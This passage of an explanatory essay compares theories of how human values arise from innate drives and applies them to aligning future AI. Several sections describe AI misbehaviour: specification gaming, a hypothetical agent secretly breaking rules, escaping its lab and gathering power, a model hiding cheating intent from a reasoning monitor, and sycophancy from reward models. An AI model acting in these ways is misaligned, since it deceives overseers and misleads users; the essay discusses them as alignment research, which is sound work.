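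Byrnes has better evidence against empowerment as an explanation of early behaviour. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. A baby can't know which skills will give it more control as an adult. Cannell answered that an animal with a bat's body would naturally end up flapping if it tried to increase its options. But Byrnes also cites experiments in which rats without a cortex still played with one another, which is hard to explain if the cortex first has to work out that play leads to control.

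These examples suggest that animals have some specific drives that empowerment doesn't replace. They don't show that status is one of them.

### Reward measured against goals

In a video game, the program awards points and sends the score to a learning agent. Nature provides no such score, so the brain has to work out how good the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace is. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the "reward paradox".

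Evolution gave animals drives such as hunger, which explain part of what they value. Juechems and Summerfield doubt that these drives explain all of it, because moods and moral attitudes also affect what things are worth. A hamburger is less appealing to someone who is nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian.

Juechems and Summerfield propose that the brain compares its current state with a desired one, called a *setpoint*, and treats any move closer to the setpoint as a reward. Psychologists have explained hunger and thirst this way since the 1940s. Juechems and Summerfield add that people also learn new setpoints, such as financial stability or moral worth.

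Suppose a man is 4 units less honest than he wants to be and has 3 units less in savings than he wants. By Pythagoras's theorem, he is 5 units from his goal. One more unit of honesty would reduce the distance to √(3² + 3²), or 4.24, which gives a reward of 0.76. One more unit of savings would reduce it to √(4² + 2²), or 4.47, which gives a reward of 0.53. He should therefore work on his honesty until the two shortfalls are equal.

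If moral worth works like this, people who have just done something good should feel less need to do more. In 2015, Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found a modest effect of this kind. The effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, so the true effect may be smaller.

The model explains how the man can be rewarded for honesty when nobody is there to reward him, but not why he has a setpoint for honesty rather than for the number of leaves on a tree. If he acquired that setpoint by admiring honest people, Juechems and Summerfield have described how a learned value works, and Byrnes may still be right about where it came from.

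### Why did opposition to slavery spread so late?

Millidge raised slavery as an objection in the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He wrote that almost nobody saw anything wrong with slavery until the eighteenth century, although many people lived with slaves and saw them suffer every day. If compassion for people nearby is innate, it did very little to help those slaves. He thinks that culture and deliberate reasoning extended people's vague social instincts, and that people eventually came to feel the conclusions as well as believe them.

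Millidge overstates the history. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery was unjust, and Gregory of Nyssa preached against owning human beings in the fourth century. Enslaved people often resisted by running away or revolting. But he is right that mass movements against slavery came late. In 1792 about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and most of them had probably never met an enslaved person.

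Byrnes replied that callous indifference is the default, because a learning system cares about almost nothing unless something makes it care. The puzzle is therefore why anyone cares about strangers at all. He thinks every social movement, whether charitable or xenophobic, draws on feelings with innate roots, such as compassion, spite or righteous indignation.

Byrnes also disagreed about how people absorb culture. A language model absorbs it by learning to predict text, but he thinks people absorb it because innate drives make them want to, and that they are particularly likely to copy people they see as high-status. This is a good point, because predicting a moral view is different from holding it. An atheist who studies a religion for years may know exactly what its followers would condemn without condemning any of it herself.

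In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a petition against slavery that offers evidence on both sides of this question. They reminded their fellow Quakers that travellers at sea feared being captured by a Turkish ship and sold as slaves. The argument depends on readers who can already feel fear and imagine it in others. But Quakers had those feelings in 1688, and their yearly meeting in Philadelphia did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. Their innate drives can hardly have changed in that time, but their arguments and the opinions of respected Quakers did.

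Byrnes says that where people end up morally is complicated and perhaps not fully determined by their instincts. He also calls the belief that slavery is fine a philosophical error. If instincts leave the outcome open, they can explain why a movement against slavery was possible, but not why it succeeded when it did.

Empowerment explains slavery better than it explains abolition. Owning people gives the owner more control and takes nearly all control from the people he owns, so their resistance is unsurprising. But Cannell would have to attribute the British petitions mainly to altruism, which he already treats as an exception. Juechems and Summerfield's model could describe a man who decides that he can't be a good person while he buys sugar grown by slaves, but it couldn't explain why so many people adopted that standard in the same few years.

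### Why do some cultures prize honour more?

*Culture Is Essential* describes a code of honour in the American South that leads men to respond violently to insults. It attributes this code to Scots-Irish settlers and argues that the code made sense where the state was too weak to protect people. White homicide rates were unusually high in poor, thinly populated areas but not in the richer plantation districts. Other researchers have argued that poverty explains much of this pattern.

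Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues tested the code more directly in 1996. At the University of Michigan, a man working for the experimenters bumped into some male students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 per cent in insulted southerners and 33 per cent in insulted northerners. Among students he didn't insult, it rose by about 40 per cent in both groups.

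People don't have to learn how to release cortisol, but the southerners had apparently learned to release more of it when insulted. Byrnes would expect this if a short-term predictor can give an innate reaction a new trigger. It also fits Millidge's view that culture determines which concepts people have strong feelings about.

It fits empowerment less well. A reputation for fighting back might protect a farmer's animals from thieves, but a student gains little control by getting upset with a stranger in a corridor. Cannell could reply that southerners learn the reaction at home, where it is useful, and keep it when they move.

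Byrnes objects to theories that derive moral feelings from what is useful. Most people find it useful to wear shoes that fit and to mark their place in a book, but they don't condemn those who do otherwise, and they drop these habits without hesitation once the habits stop being useful. He thinks people feel differently about honour or honesty because of Approval Reward.

### People who lack sympathy or guilt

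Some people with psychopathy know what others consider wrong but don't seem to care. Maaike Cima and colleagues reported in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Other studies have found differences in their moral judgement, so their understanding may not be completely normal, but it is usually much better than their behaviour.

Psychopathy is a problem for Millidge if learning moral concepts from other people is enough to make someone care about them. In his full account, the brain also has to connect those concepts with reward, so he could say that this step fails in psychopaths. But he would then need to explain why it succeeds in most people, and innate social reactions are the obvious candidate. Cannell can explain psychopathy more easily because he treats altruism separately from the desire for control. He can say that psychopaths want control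 as much as anyone but have little altruism. Juechems and Summerfield could say that psychopaths have no setpoint for moral worth, but that only redescribes the problem.

In a 2005 study of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. This is evidence against a purely cultural account, but it doesn't identify an innate drive, since genes could affect callousness in many other ways. The estimate also applies only to the environments in the study. If the children's upbringings had differed more, genes might have accounted for less of the difference.

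Upbringing seems to matter. Luke Hyde and colleagues reported in 2016 that adopted toddlers were more callous if their biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, even though the children had little or no contact with those mothers. The link was weaker when adoptive mothers gave their children a lot of praise and encouragement. Byrnes and Millidge can both accept this result, because praise could strengthen an innate social reaction or help attach reward to moral concepts.

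### Where the disagreements are real

Part of the dispute is over what "values" means. Cannell uses the word for long-term goals such as saving the world, which Byrnes calls explicit goals, and both think people learn them. Byrnes agrees that the content of moral norms varies between cultures. When a reader of *Computational anatomy of human values* suggested that innate rewards still shape adult values, Millidge agreed that their influence is significant and said he had emphasised language because people underrate it.

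Suppose a woman gave up sugar in 1792 because slaves had grown it. Her sympathy for them was innate, but she learned from a pamphlet that buying sugar supported slavery. At seventy, she still refuses sugar in her tea, although she no longer feels anything when she does and nobody praises her. Her value has an innate origin and cultural content, and may no longer depend on reward. Byrnes could trace it to sympathy and Millidge could trace it to the pamphlet without contradicting each other.

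They do disagree about what happened in her brain when she first came to care. Millidge thinks the cortex can make almost any concept rewarding through its connections to the dopamine system. In Byrnes's model, she comes to care only if the thought of slavery sets off an innate reaction, such as distress at someone else's pain. Her brain's own estimate that abolition is good is not enough. If researchers could block such reactions in people learning about an injustice for the first time, Byrnes would expect them to understand it without starting to care, whereas Millidge would expect at least some of them to care anyway.

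Millidge and Byrnes may also disagree about whether she could have given up sugar just by asking herself what she should do. Millidge thinks people can plan this way without using the reward system. Byrnes's rule about wants implies that something about the plan has to appeal to her, even if it is only the thought of being someone who does what she should.

Byrnes's disagreement with Cannell might be easier to test, at least in animals that compete for rank. If the desire for status has its own cells, silencing them should make an animal indifferent to rank without changing how it explores or solves puzzles. If that desire is just one form of a general drive for control, there should be no group of cells whose silencing affects only the desire for status.

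## In what ways do learned goals come apart from the drives behind them?

Even if every human goal starts from an innate drive, the goal may stop serving that drive. This mismatch between a drive and the goal someone learned because of it is the *learning gap*. The drive itself may also do nothing to help the person pass on their genes. This mismatch between a drive and reproductive fitness is the *fitness gap*, and people often confuse it with the learning gap.

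Sugar is mostly an example of the fitness gap. Natural selection favoured a liking for sweetness because sweet foods usually contained energy, which our ancestors often lacked. A man who drinks two litres of lemonade a day gets what the drive responds to, so his learned goal matches the drive, though he may develop diabetes. There would be a learning gap only if he kept buying lemonade after he stopped enjoying it.

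Addictive drugs can show both gaps. Heroin shows the fitness gap because it acts on receptors for the body's own opioids, so early doses feel good although they do nothing for survival. The learning gap can appear later, when users want the drug more than they enjoy it. In 1991, R. J. Lamb and colleagues measured this gap directly, in a study of only five men who had been addicted to opioids. The men could earn injections by pressing a lever thousands of times. Most kept pressing for a low dose of morphine that they could not tell from a placebo, but not for the placebo itself.

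Flattery usually exploits a gap between a drive and the benefit it evolved to secure. Consider a manager who enjoys his assistant's praise for a dull speech. If Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, the manager's brain responds to how pleased she seems, so a faked smile works as long as he believes it. Natural selection presumably favoured this reward because people who really liked our ancestors also helped them. Suppose he then learns that she praises everyone, and her compliments stop pleasing him. If he still seeks them, there is also a gap between his learned goal and the drive, because he is pursuing something that no longer rewards him.

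Neither gap has to be bad for people. The psychiatrist Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, gives the example of birth control, which makes people better off while reducing how many children they have. The sweetener aspartame activates the same taste receptor as sugar, about 200 times as powerfully, and people buy it because it tastes sweet without the calories of sugar.

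### Rat tails and dopamine

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. When the payments ended, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more rats than before.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this story in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to introduce a theory of *proxy failure*. A regulator (the government) has a goal (fewer rats) that it can't easily observe, so it rewards agents (the residents) according to a proxy (tails). Pressure towards failure arises when the agents' rewards depend on the proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal.

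Suppose, with made-up scores, that a fig rates 5 for sweetness and 5 for food value, while a bitter root rates 1 and 4. Someone who always picks the sweetest food will choose the fig, which is also the more nourishing of the two. If we add lemonade, with a sweetness of 8 and a food value of 1, the same person following the same rule will choose the least nourishing of the three.

John and colleagues apply the theory to addiction. The regulator is a circuit through the striatum, thalamus and prefrontal cortex that sets priorities among behaviours. The agents are the brain's representations of actions and objects, which compete for attention and time. The proxy is the dopamine signal, along with the changes it makes to connections between neurons. A proxy goal, by contrast, is something the person pursues. A drug that raises dopamine strengthens the representations that lead to taking it. This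 happens through ordinary learning and doesn't require deliberate cheating.

In 2004 David Redish described one way a drug's learned value could keep rising however little the user enjoys it. In temporal-difference learning, the value of a food with a reward of 1 stops rising near 1, because the prediction error shrinks to zero. Redish proposed that a drug adds some dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel, so the error never falls below D. If D is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, every dose adds at least 0.1 to the drug's value, and a hundred doses add at least 10.

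In Redish's model, cocaine always produces a positive prediction error, so blocking should fail. A rat that already expects cocaine after one cue should still learn about a second cue. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that cocaine produced blocking much as food does. The simplest version of the model is therefore probably wrong, though drugs could still distort learning in a less extreme way.

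Researchers have measured the effects of drugs on dopamine many times, but the claim that addiction and the Hanoi rats are examples of one process is an interpretation of those measurements. John and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure. They also stress that pressure towards failure does not guarantee it, since self-control, laws and other people keep most of us from pursuing every rewarding chemical.

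They have trouble separating the fitness gap from the learning gap because they let the brain's goal be fitness, utility or wellbeing. Taking a contraceptive pill is a failure if the goal is fitness but may be a success if the goal is wellbeing. In their response to critics, they accept that any claim of failure depends on the chosen goal. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy went further in 1988 and treated an addict's drug use as what he prefers, which would mean it isn't a failure.

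### Do many drives protect against one bad one?

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, argue that having many different goals is the brain's main defence against pursuing one at the expense of fitness. For example, someone who wants only sweetness is more likely to drink too much lemonade than someone who also wants water, rest and company. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and the cortex and striatum learn many more goals that serve these drives. Each goal is a poor proxy for fitness by itself, but they do better when balanced against each other. On this view, the system gets stuck on one goal in addiction.

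Their commentary reports no experiment, but some evidence supports their claim. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues gave rats that had learned to take heroin or methamphetamine a choice between the drug and a short time with another rat. The rats, including many that had met the researchers' criteria for addiction, almost always chose the other rat.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that monkeys chose electrical stimulation of the brain over things they needed to survive, just as the rats preferred it to food. These animals still had working circuits for hunger and thirst. Separate drives may protect an animal from a flaw in one of them, such as an excessive liking for sugar, but may offer less protection from an electrode or drug that acts on the signal they share. Hunger also fades after a meal, whereas stimulation may never make an animal feel anything like full.

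### When is a reward a hijacking?

Ainslie doubts that anything about the reward itself distinguishes addiction from ordinary motivation. In his view, the same process makes people want to finish a novel and want another drink. Only the time course differs, because addictive preferences are temporary and a real goal outlasts them.

One explanation for temporary preferences is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the present value of a reward is:

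value now = size of reward / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 0.25 per hour, and a man can either drink at nine tonight, which is worth 50 to him, or have a clear head at nine tomorrow morning, which is worth 100. At nine this morning, the drink is worth 12.5 and the clear head 14.3, so he plans to stay sober. By one in the afternoon both are worth 16.7. At nine in the evening the drink is worth 50 and the clear head only 25, so he drinks, and the next morning he regrets it. If rewards lost the same fraction of their value with every hour of delay, his preference would never reverse.

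Hyperbolic discounting has been a standard result in experiments with animals and people, but using it to define addiction is Ainslie's own proposal. Under that definition, smoking is a normal goal for a contented smoker who never wishes to quit, even if it kills him, because his preference is stable. Ainslie accepts that such a case would differ from other goals only in its eventual effect on fitness.

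He also thinks that reward is more plastic than most researchers assume. People can get it from a belief, entirely in imagination, and a belief that makes a good enough story can become a goal in itself. One of his examples is a buyer's belief that his painting is by Matisse. The belief gives him pleasure only if something, such as an expert's endorsement, makes it stand out from other stories he could tell himself.

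If Ainslie is right, the learning gap is harder to define. The owner's goal is still tied to reward, because he enjoys his pride in the Matisse, but it may have little to do with any drive in the hypothalamus. Byrnes would look for an innate reaction behind the pleasure, perhaps to imagined admiration from visitors, but neither he nor Ainslie has shown what happens in the owner's brain.

### Did evolution succeed with social status?

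The online essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* offers social status as a counterexample to the claim that evolution failed to give humans its own "goal". People who make that claim often point to condoms, which let people have sex without having children. The sources of status vary between cultures and include money, military success and technical skill. Yet people recognise status almost everywhere, and some plan for decades to get it, in careers their ancestors could not have imagined.

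After heavy criticism, the essay's author conceded that it was badly written and restated a narrower claim. He argued that evolution isn't limited to making people want things close to the senses, such as sweetness or unwrinkled skin. He did not claim that evolution had aligned humans with fitness, or that aligning an artificial agent would be easy. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile usually still finds her attractive, which suggests that he responds to her looks rather than her fertility. But people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces, so they don't seem to want only a certain kind of look or tone of voice.

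Byrnes replied that the senses are indirectly involved. On his account, Approval Reward starts with people who are physically present and then spreads to situations that seem similar, such as an online conversation. This mechanism relies on feelings that people know from their own experience, such as happiness, so it couldn't have evolved to make people want to spread their genes.

He also questioned whether the success is real. People may have used the word "status" for whatever Approval Reward makes humans want, in which case the match proves little. Another commenter noted that learning about the role of grooming in primate status had not made him want anyone to groom him. To test the essay's claim, researchers would need a definition of status that doesn't depend on what people pursue, and the discussion didn't produce one. The essay is a fair objection to the view that innate drives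 can reach only simple sensations. It has little bearing on the fitness gap, since people can pursue status skillfully and have no children.

### Too much updating and too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes separates learning about the world from learning what to want. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing her desires, while trying a new sport and loving it gives her a new desire. In his account, goals can go wrong when a brain does too much or too little of this second kind of learning.

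*Over-sculpting* means updating desires until they fit the reward signal so closely that they exploit its flaws. Suppose the flattered manager gets an average reward of 0.8 from talking to his assistant and 0.2 from an honest colleague who sometimes criticises him. His brain learns both values accurately. Over the years he promotes flatterers and avoids everyone else, and his decisions get worse because nobody tells him about his mistakes.

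*Under-sculpting* means stopping or limiting the updates, so that early or mistaken desires persist. A boy of twelve dances at a party, and his classmates laugh. At forty he still avoids dancing, though he would probably enjoy it and his friends would be delighted. His expectation of being laughed at was reasonable at twelve, but because he avoids dancing, it has had no chance to change. Phobias can persist for similar reasons.

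Under-sculpting leaves a learning gap, which protects people from some flaws in the innate drive. Closing that gap through over-sculpting leaves them fully exposed to the drive's flaws.

The same two failures occur in artificial agents, where the designer's intention takes the place of fitness. In *specification gaming*, an agent earns the reward its designers specified without doing what they meant. Byrnes gives the hypothetical example of an AI that learns from human feedback and forces people to give it good ratings. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that earned reward during training and keeps pursuing it when it no longer does. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

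Byrnes attributes goal misgeneralisation to a failure to update desires, and specification gaming to updates that make desires worse. More training with the coin in different places should teach the game-playing agent to look for the coin, whereas training the other AI further would only make it better at extracting ratings.

Byrnes has since withdrawn one use of this idea. In a thought experiment, a supernatural being offers to give his wife a small bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever find out. Byrnes would refuse. He used to attribute his refusal partly to under-sculpting, because people don't unlearn compassion for those who are far away. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he instead attributes it to an innate reward that responds to his belief about whether the aliens are happy. He now thinks under-sculpting alone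 produces phobias and risk aversion rather than kindness.

### Why stopping early is not enough

If too much updating leads to specification gaming, an engineer might stop the updates after a while. Machine-learning engineers already use *early stopping* to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises chance details of its training data. Early stopping works when the model learns the real pattern before it learns those details.

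Byrnes argues that a child may develop an unintended desire before the intended one. Suppose she tells ten lies, and her parents catch three of them and scold her each time. "Getting caught lying is bad" fits all ten experiences, while "lying is bad" fits only three, so she is likely to learn to avoid getting caught first. If so, stopping her learning earlier would not have left her honest. Byrnes says he is pretty sure that the worse lesson comes first in such cases, but he supports this with an argument, not an experiment.

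Training on an imperfect reward sometimes has a good stopping point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested many simulated environments and often found that such training first improved performance on the true goal and then made it worse. The paper gives a method for stopping in time, but the method needs a limit on how far the imperfect reward can differ from the true one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can supply this limit for a general-purpose system, because nobody can write down everything people want from it. If so, the turning point can't be located in advance.

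Ordinary early stopping also freezes every desire at once. Byrnes thinks any useful version would have to be selective, as when people update certain social feelings only when they are with other people. A selective version would still not determine which desires to protect.

### Staying away from what would change you

Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. He can know that cigarettes are rewarding without wanting one, because that is only a belief about the world. If he smoked a few, the reward would change what he wants.

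Solomon's dogs also avoided an experience that would have changed them, but they didn't know that the shock was off. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he expects smoking to teach his brain something he doesn't want it to learn, which takes some understanding of his own mind as well as of tobacco.

People can protect themselves in the same way from temporary preferences they already have. Ainslie mentions a gene, common in some populations, that makes alcohol less attractive. Many carriers flush and feel sick when they drink. The drug disulfiram has a similar effect, so the man who prefers a clear head at nine in the morning can take a tablet then to make drinking that evening much less appealing.

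Avoiding experiences that would change a goal protects bad goals as well as good ones. Someone who hates immigrants may refuse to eat with them partly because he suspects that he would like them. People also often have good reason to refuse a change that would feel wonderful. Byrnes imagines a man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a meditation workshop. The workshop would make him happier and leave him at peace with the world as it is, but he would stop working on the campaign.

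An agent that cares about the distant future will usually want to keep its current goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them. Byrnes considers this a strong tendency but not a law. Radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many adults are glad that their desires have changed and call it growing wiser. He admits that a cynic would say these adults had no choice about changing and are making the best of it.

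### The two dilemmas

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sets out two related dilemmas.

Byrnes uses the term *visceral reaction updating dilemma* for the choice his pessimist described, between correcting gut feelings forever and stopping at some point. A mind that keeps correcting them will sometimes learn from a misleading signal. Byrnes worries elsewhere that people will get addicted to digital friends that flatter them. A lonely man who talks to one every evening would learn that it is better company than his neighbours, which is correct if judged only by his reward signal.

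A mind that stops correcting its learned goals is left with feelings that no longer fit the world. For example, a woman's sense that stealing is wrong may have formed when another child took her toys. Copying a film leaves the owner with the film, so her feeling gives her no clear guidance about whether copying is stealing.

The *value drift dilemma* concerns whole values, such as the belief that torture is wrong. If a mind doesn't lock its values in, nobody can predict what it will want after its circumstances change greatly. A police recruit may find torture horrifying, join a unit that uses it, and regard it as routine twenty years later. But if a mind does lock them in, it can't improve them, and they may suit new circumstances badly. A European who had locked in the common values of 1650 would have tolerated slavery permanently.

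Both dilemmas are based on argument, and Byrnes points out that they would apply to the human future even if nobody built a powerful AI. He leans towards continued change in both, and he hopes that an intelligent agent will use foresight to preserve the values it cares about most. Foresight works well against cigarette addiction, because a person can read about it before smoking for the first time. It might not have helped the recruit, who may never have faced a decision that looked like giving up his objection to torture.

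## Could an artificial agent be anchored in the same way?

Byrnes hopes that something like human social drives could keep a future artificial agent decent. This agent, which he calls *brain-like AGI* (artificial general intelligence), would be at least as capable as a person and would learn the way he thinks the brain does, from rewards that a separate system supplies. Nobody has built one, so his proposals are untested.

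Such an agent would need a *reward function*, the part of its program that calculates how much reward it gets at each moment. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that researchers have just built such an agent and that it lies and cheats whenever doing so earns more reward. They ask him what reward function to write instead. He assumes that other groups will have similar agents within a year or two, so stopping this group's work would not help much.

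Byrnes starts from human drives because they sometimes lead to honesty and compassion, which he doesn't expect from any reward function in the research literature. He also argues that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like agent can too, and that if people can't, we are doomed anyway. This argument depends heavily on what counts as sufficiently human-like. People grow up slowly, in human bodies and among others about as powerful as they are. Byrnes acknowledges that an agent with the same drives but a different upbringing and far more power might behave very differently.

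He wouldn't copy every drive. In his model of the brain, spite comes from classing someone as an enemy, so a programmer could prevent it by permanently setting that classification to "friend". But he worries that an agent incapable of spite might be worse at modelling it in people.

Sympathy alone would also be dangerous, because an agent that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes wants to balance it with Approval Reward, which in people leads to pride in respecting what others want. He expects that sympathy can be strong enough to have an effect without being so strong that the agent drugs people, but he doesn't know where that range lies.

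Marblestone's essay, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, agrees that studying how the brain's steering system trains the learner could give alignment researchers some of their most useful ideas. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an agent's motives need not resemble ours, as long as they lead it to behave safely whenever it has a dangerous option. Byrnes is not committed to copying biology either, and would be surprised if that turned out to be the best plan.

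### Rewards that depend on behaviour or on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, as a video game score does. Other rewards also depend on what the agent is thinking. In his theory, Approval Reward is one of these, because a woman alone at her desk can get it by imagining that her manager is pleased.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. He thinks the robot would learn to want to be noticed following rules, rather than come to take pride in following them.

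Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for doing a job honestly. If it cheats, it gets 1.5 when nobody notices and −3 when somebody does. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the average reward for cheating is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.05, slightly more than for honesty. If the robot gets better at hiding its cheating and the chance falls to 1 per cent, the average rises to about 1.46. Its owner would then have to raise the penalty from 3 to more than 48.5 to make honesty more rewarding than cheating.

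If the robot also loses 1 whenever it believes it is cheating, cheating is worth only 0.46, and getting better at hiding can never raise that above 0.5.

Parents also use rewards and punishments, for instance to teach a one-year-old to say "please" and not to hit. *Endogenous alignment* argues that this works because children already have instincts that make them teachable. If so, a robot without those instincts might learn only to look polite from the same praise that teaches a child to be polite.

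Byrnes thinks thought-dependent rewards are necessary for a safe agent of this kind, but not sufficient. Curiosity, for example, also rewards an agent for what is going on in its mind, but he thinks it makes the problem worse.

The reward function also needs accurate information about the agent's thoughts. Designers could give the agent emotions like ours and let it learn to recognise them in itself, as Byrnes thinks people do. Or they could let it watch many videos of people, then search its network for the concepts it has formed of their feelings and label those concepts. Byrnes leans towards the second approach, but the labels may become inaccurate as the agent's concepts change.

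An agent might also learn to think in ways that the reward function misclassifies. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on programming tasks while a second model monitored its written reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate. Written reasoning is partly behaviour, so a reward based on the network's internal activity might be harder to evade. But training would still favour any cheating that the reward function failed to detect.

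People have a similar weakness. Byrnes thinks we constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, based partly on which feels better.

### The button that harms distant aliens

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a series of daily offers to Byrnes from an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that will spare 100,000 people HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for anything to pass between them. Nobody will ever know, and he would press it. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth, when Omega offers a bubble tea for a planet of aliens, he would refuse.

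Byrnes compares himself with an agent in a laboratory whose reward depends only on its behaviour. The agent breaks a minor rule, gains by it and isn't caught. The same thing happens with slightly bigger rules, and it learns that breaking rules in secret brings reward. Eventually it may copy itself out of the laboratory and start gathering power. Byrnes and the agent both get chances to do increasingly harmful things with no risk of punishment, but only the agent learns to take them.

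If Byrnes pressed the button, he would know what had happened to the aliens, and he thinks this would feel bad as immediately as stubbing his toe. If the tea is worth 0.1 to him and the knowledge is worth −5, pressing the button is worth −4.9. The agent gets no such penalty, so pressing the button is worth 0.1 to it.

In 2025 Byrnes partly credited a pause in some social learning when nobody else is around, but in 2026 he decided he had overstated its role. The reward has to depend on the right thing, in this case his belief about whether the aliens are happy.

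If an agent is punished only when it is caught, and its desires then stop changing, it might stay nervous about breaking rules even where nobody could catch it, much as a person with a phobia stays afraid of a harmless spider. But it would be nervous about punishment and might not care about the aliens at all. If its reward depended instead on whether it believed the aliens were happy, it could keep learning, and it would learn from each harmful choice not to make another.

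A reward that depends on a belief also gives the agent a reason to change the belief. Byrnes could have his wife's tea and a clear conscience if he persuaded himself that aliens don't feel pain. An artificial agent might persuade itself that people don't feel pain, unless it also cared about having true beliefs.

One reader doubted that human compassion is as reliable as the story suggests. He guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep pressing the button, and he thought people behave well largely because they depend on one another and often get caught when they don't. Byrnes agreed, and uses the example only to show that such compassion is possible.

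### Two routes to a virtue

Byrnes wants the agent to take pride in being honest. He describes two ways this might happen, which he calls "person-first" and "desire-first".

On the person-first route, the agent wants the approval of someone it admires who values honesty, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. Parents have little say in whom their teenagers admire, but the programmers could choose Hugh themselves, using software that recognises him on video. However, they could not choose what the agent learns from his approval.

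Suppose Hugh approves of 100 of an agent's answers, 90 of them true and 10 wrong but convincing. The goal "tell Hugh what convinces him" explains all 100 approvals, while "tell Hugh the truth" explains only 90, so an agent that learns accurately will end up trying to convince him.

Byrnes also expects the agent to learn to seem honest first, as a child may first learn not to get caught lying, so stopping training early wouldn't preserve its honesty. Nobody has tested this in the kind of agent he describes, and the order might depend on how often Hugh checked the answers before reacting. Many people also seem to learn real honesty from parents they admire, which Byrnes would have to explain by something other than approval.

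Byrnes traces his own honesty to an innate dislike of being confused. On the desire-first route, the agent starts with this dislike, which has to turn into pride in explaining things honestly to others. Byrnes is unsure how that happens in people.

Byrnes suggests two ways that a man's love of wine could make him proud to be a wine lover. The man may admire other enthusiasts and so be proud to resemble them. More directly, his own excitement may somehow affect how he imagines other people see him, even if they don't care about wine. Byrnes used to attribute this second mechanism to a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. That would be a problem for alignment, because a clever agent would notice the mistake and might then lose its pride. Byrnes now leans towards some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts, which could survive in an agent that knows tastes differ. He is still quite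 uncertain about this, and he doesn't know whether the agent would need human-like emotions for the desire-first route to work.

He hopes to produce a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies the dangers of advanced AI and tells people about their options, whether or not they like what they hear. This is his favourite plan, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail. He admits he may like the idea partly because the agent would resemble him. He would still give it some desire for approval from real people, because it has to talk to them.

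### How human ratings train a language model

Language models already learn from something like approval. They first learn to predict human text. Next, in the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, describe the usual formulas. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

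chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The language model is then trained to maximise its average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β (beta) times a measure of how much its answers differ from those it gave before this training.

Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60 per cent of the time. An accurate reward model scores the flattering answer about 0.41 higher. If the language model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, the best policy flatters 60 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, the best policy flatters 98 per cent of the time, which greatly exaggerates the raters' mild preference.

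This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. Wang and colleagues describe a test of twelve models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at working out what the user believed.

The reward model works much like the internal social reward in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid. Both learn from people's reactions (simulated ones, in the grid) and then substitute for them, and a learner can exploit the mistakes of either. Wang and colleagues report that, as training continues, a model's score often keeps rising after the quality of its answers has begun to fall. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this, but each round helps less than the one before. This suggests that new feedback from people can help keep a learned goal stable, though the learner can still exploit the reward's mistakes.

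The reward model's score differs from human approval in other ways. The reward model scores the text of an answer, so the score doesn't depend on whether the language model "believes" what it has written. In Byrnes's terms, this is a behaviour-only reward. The reward model is also not normally used in conversations after training, whereas people keep feeling approval, real or imagined, throughout their lives.

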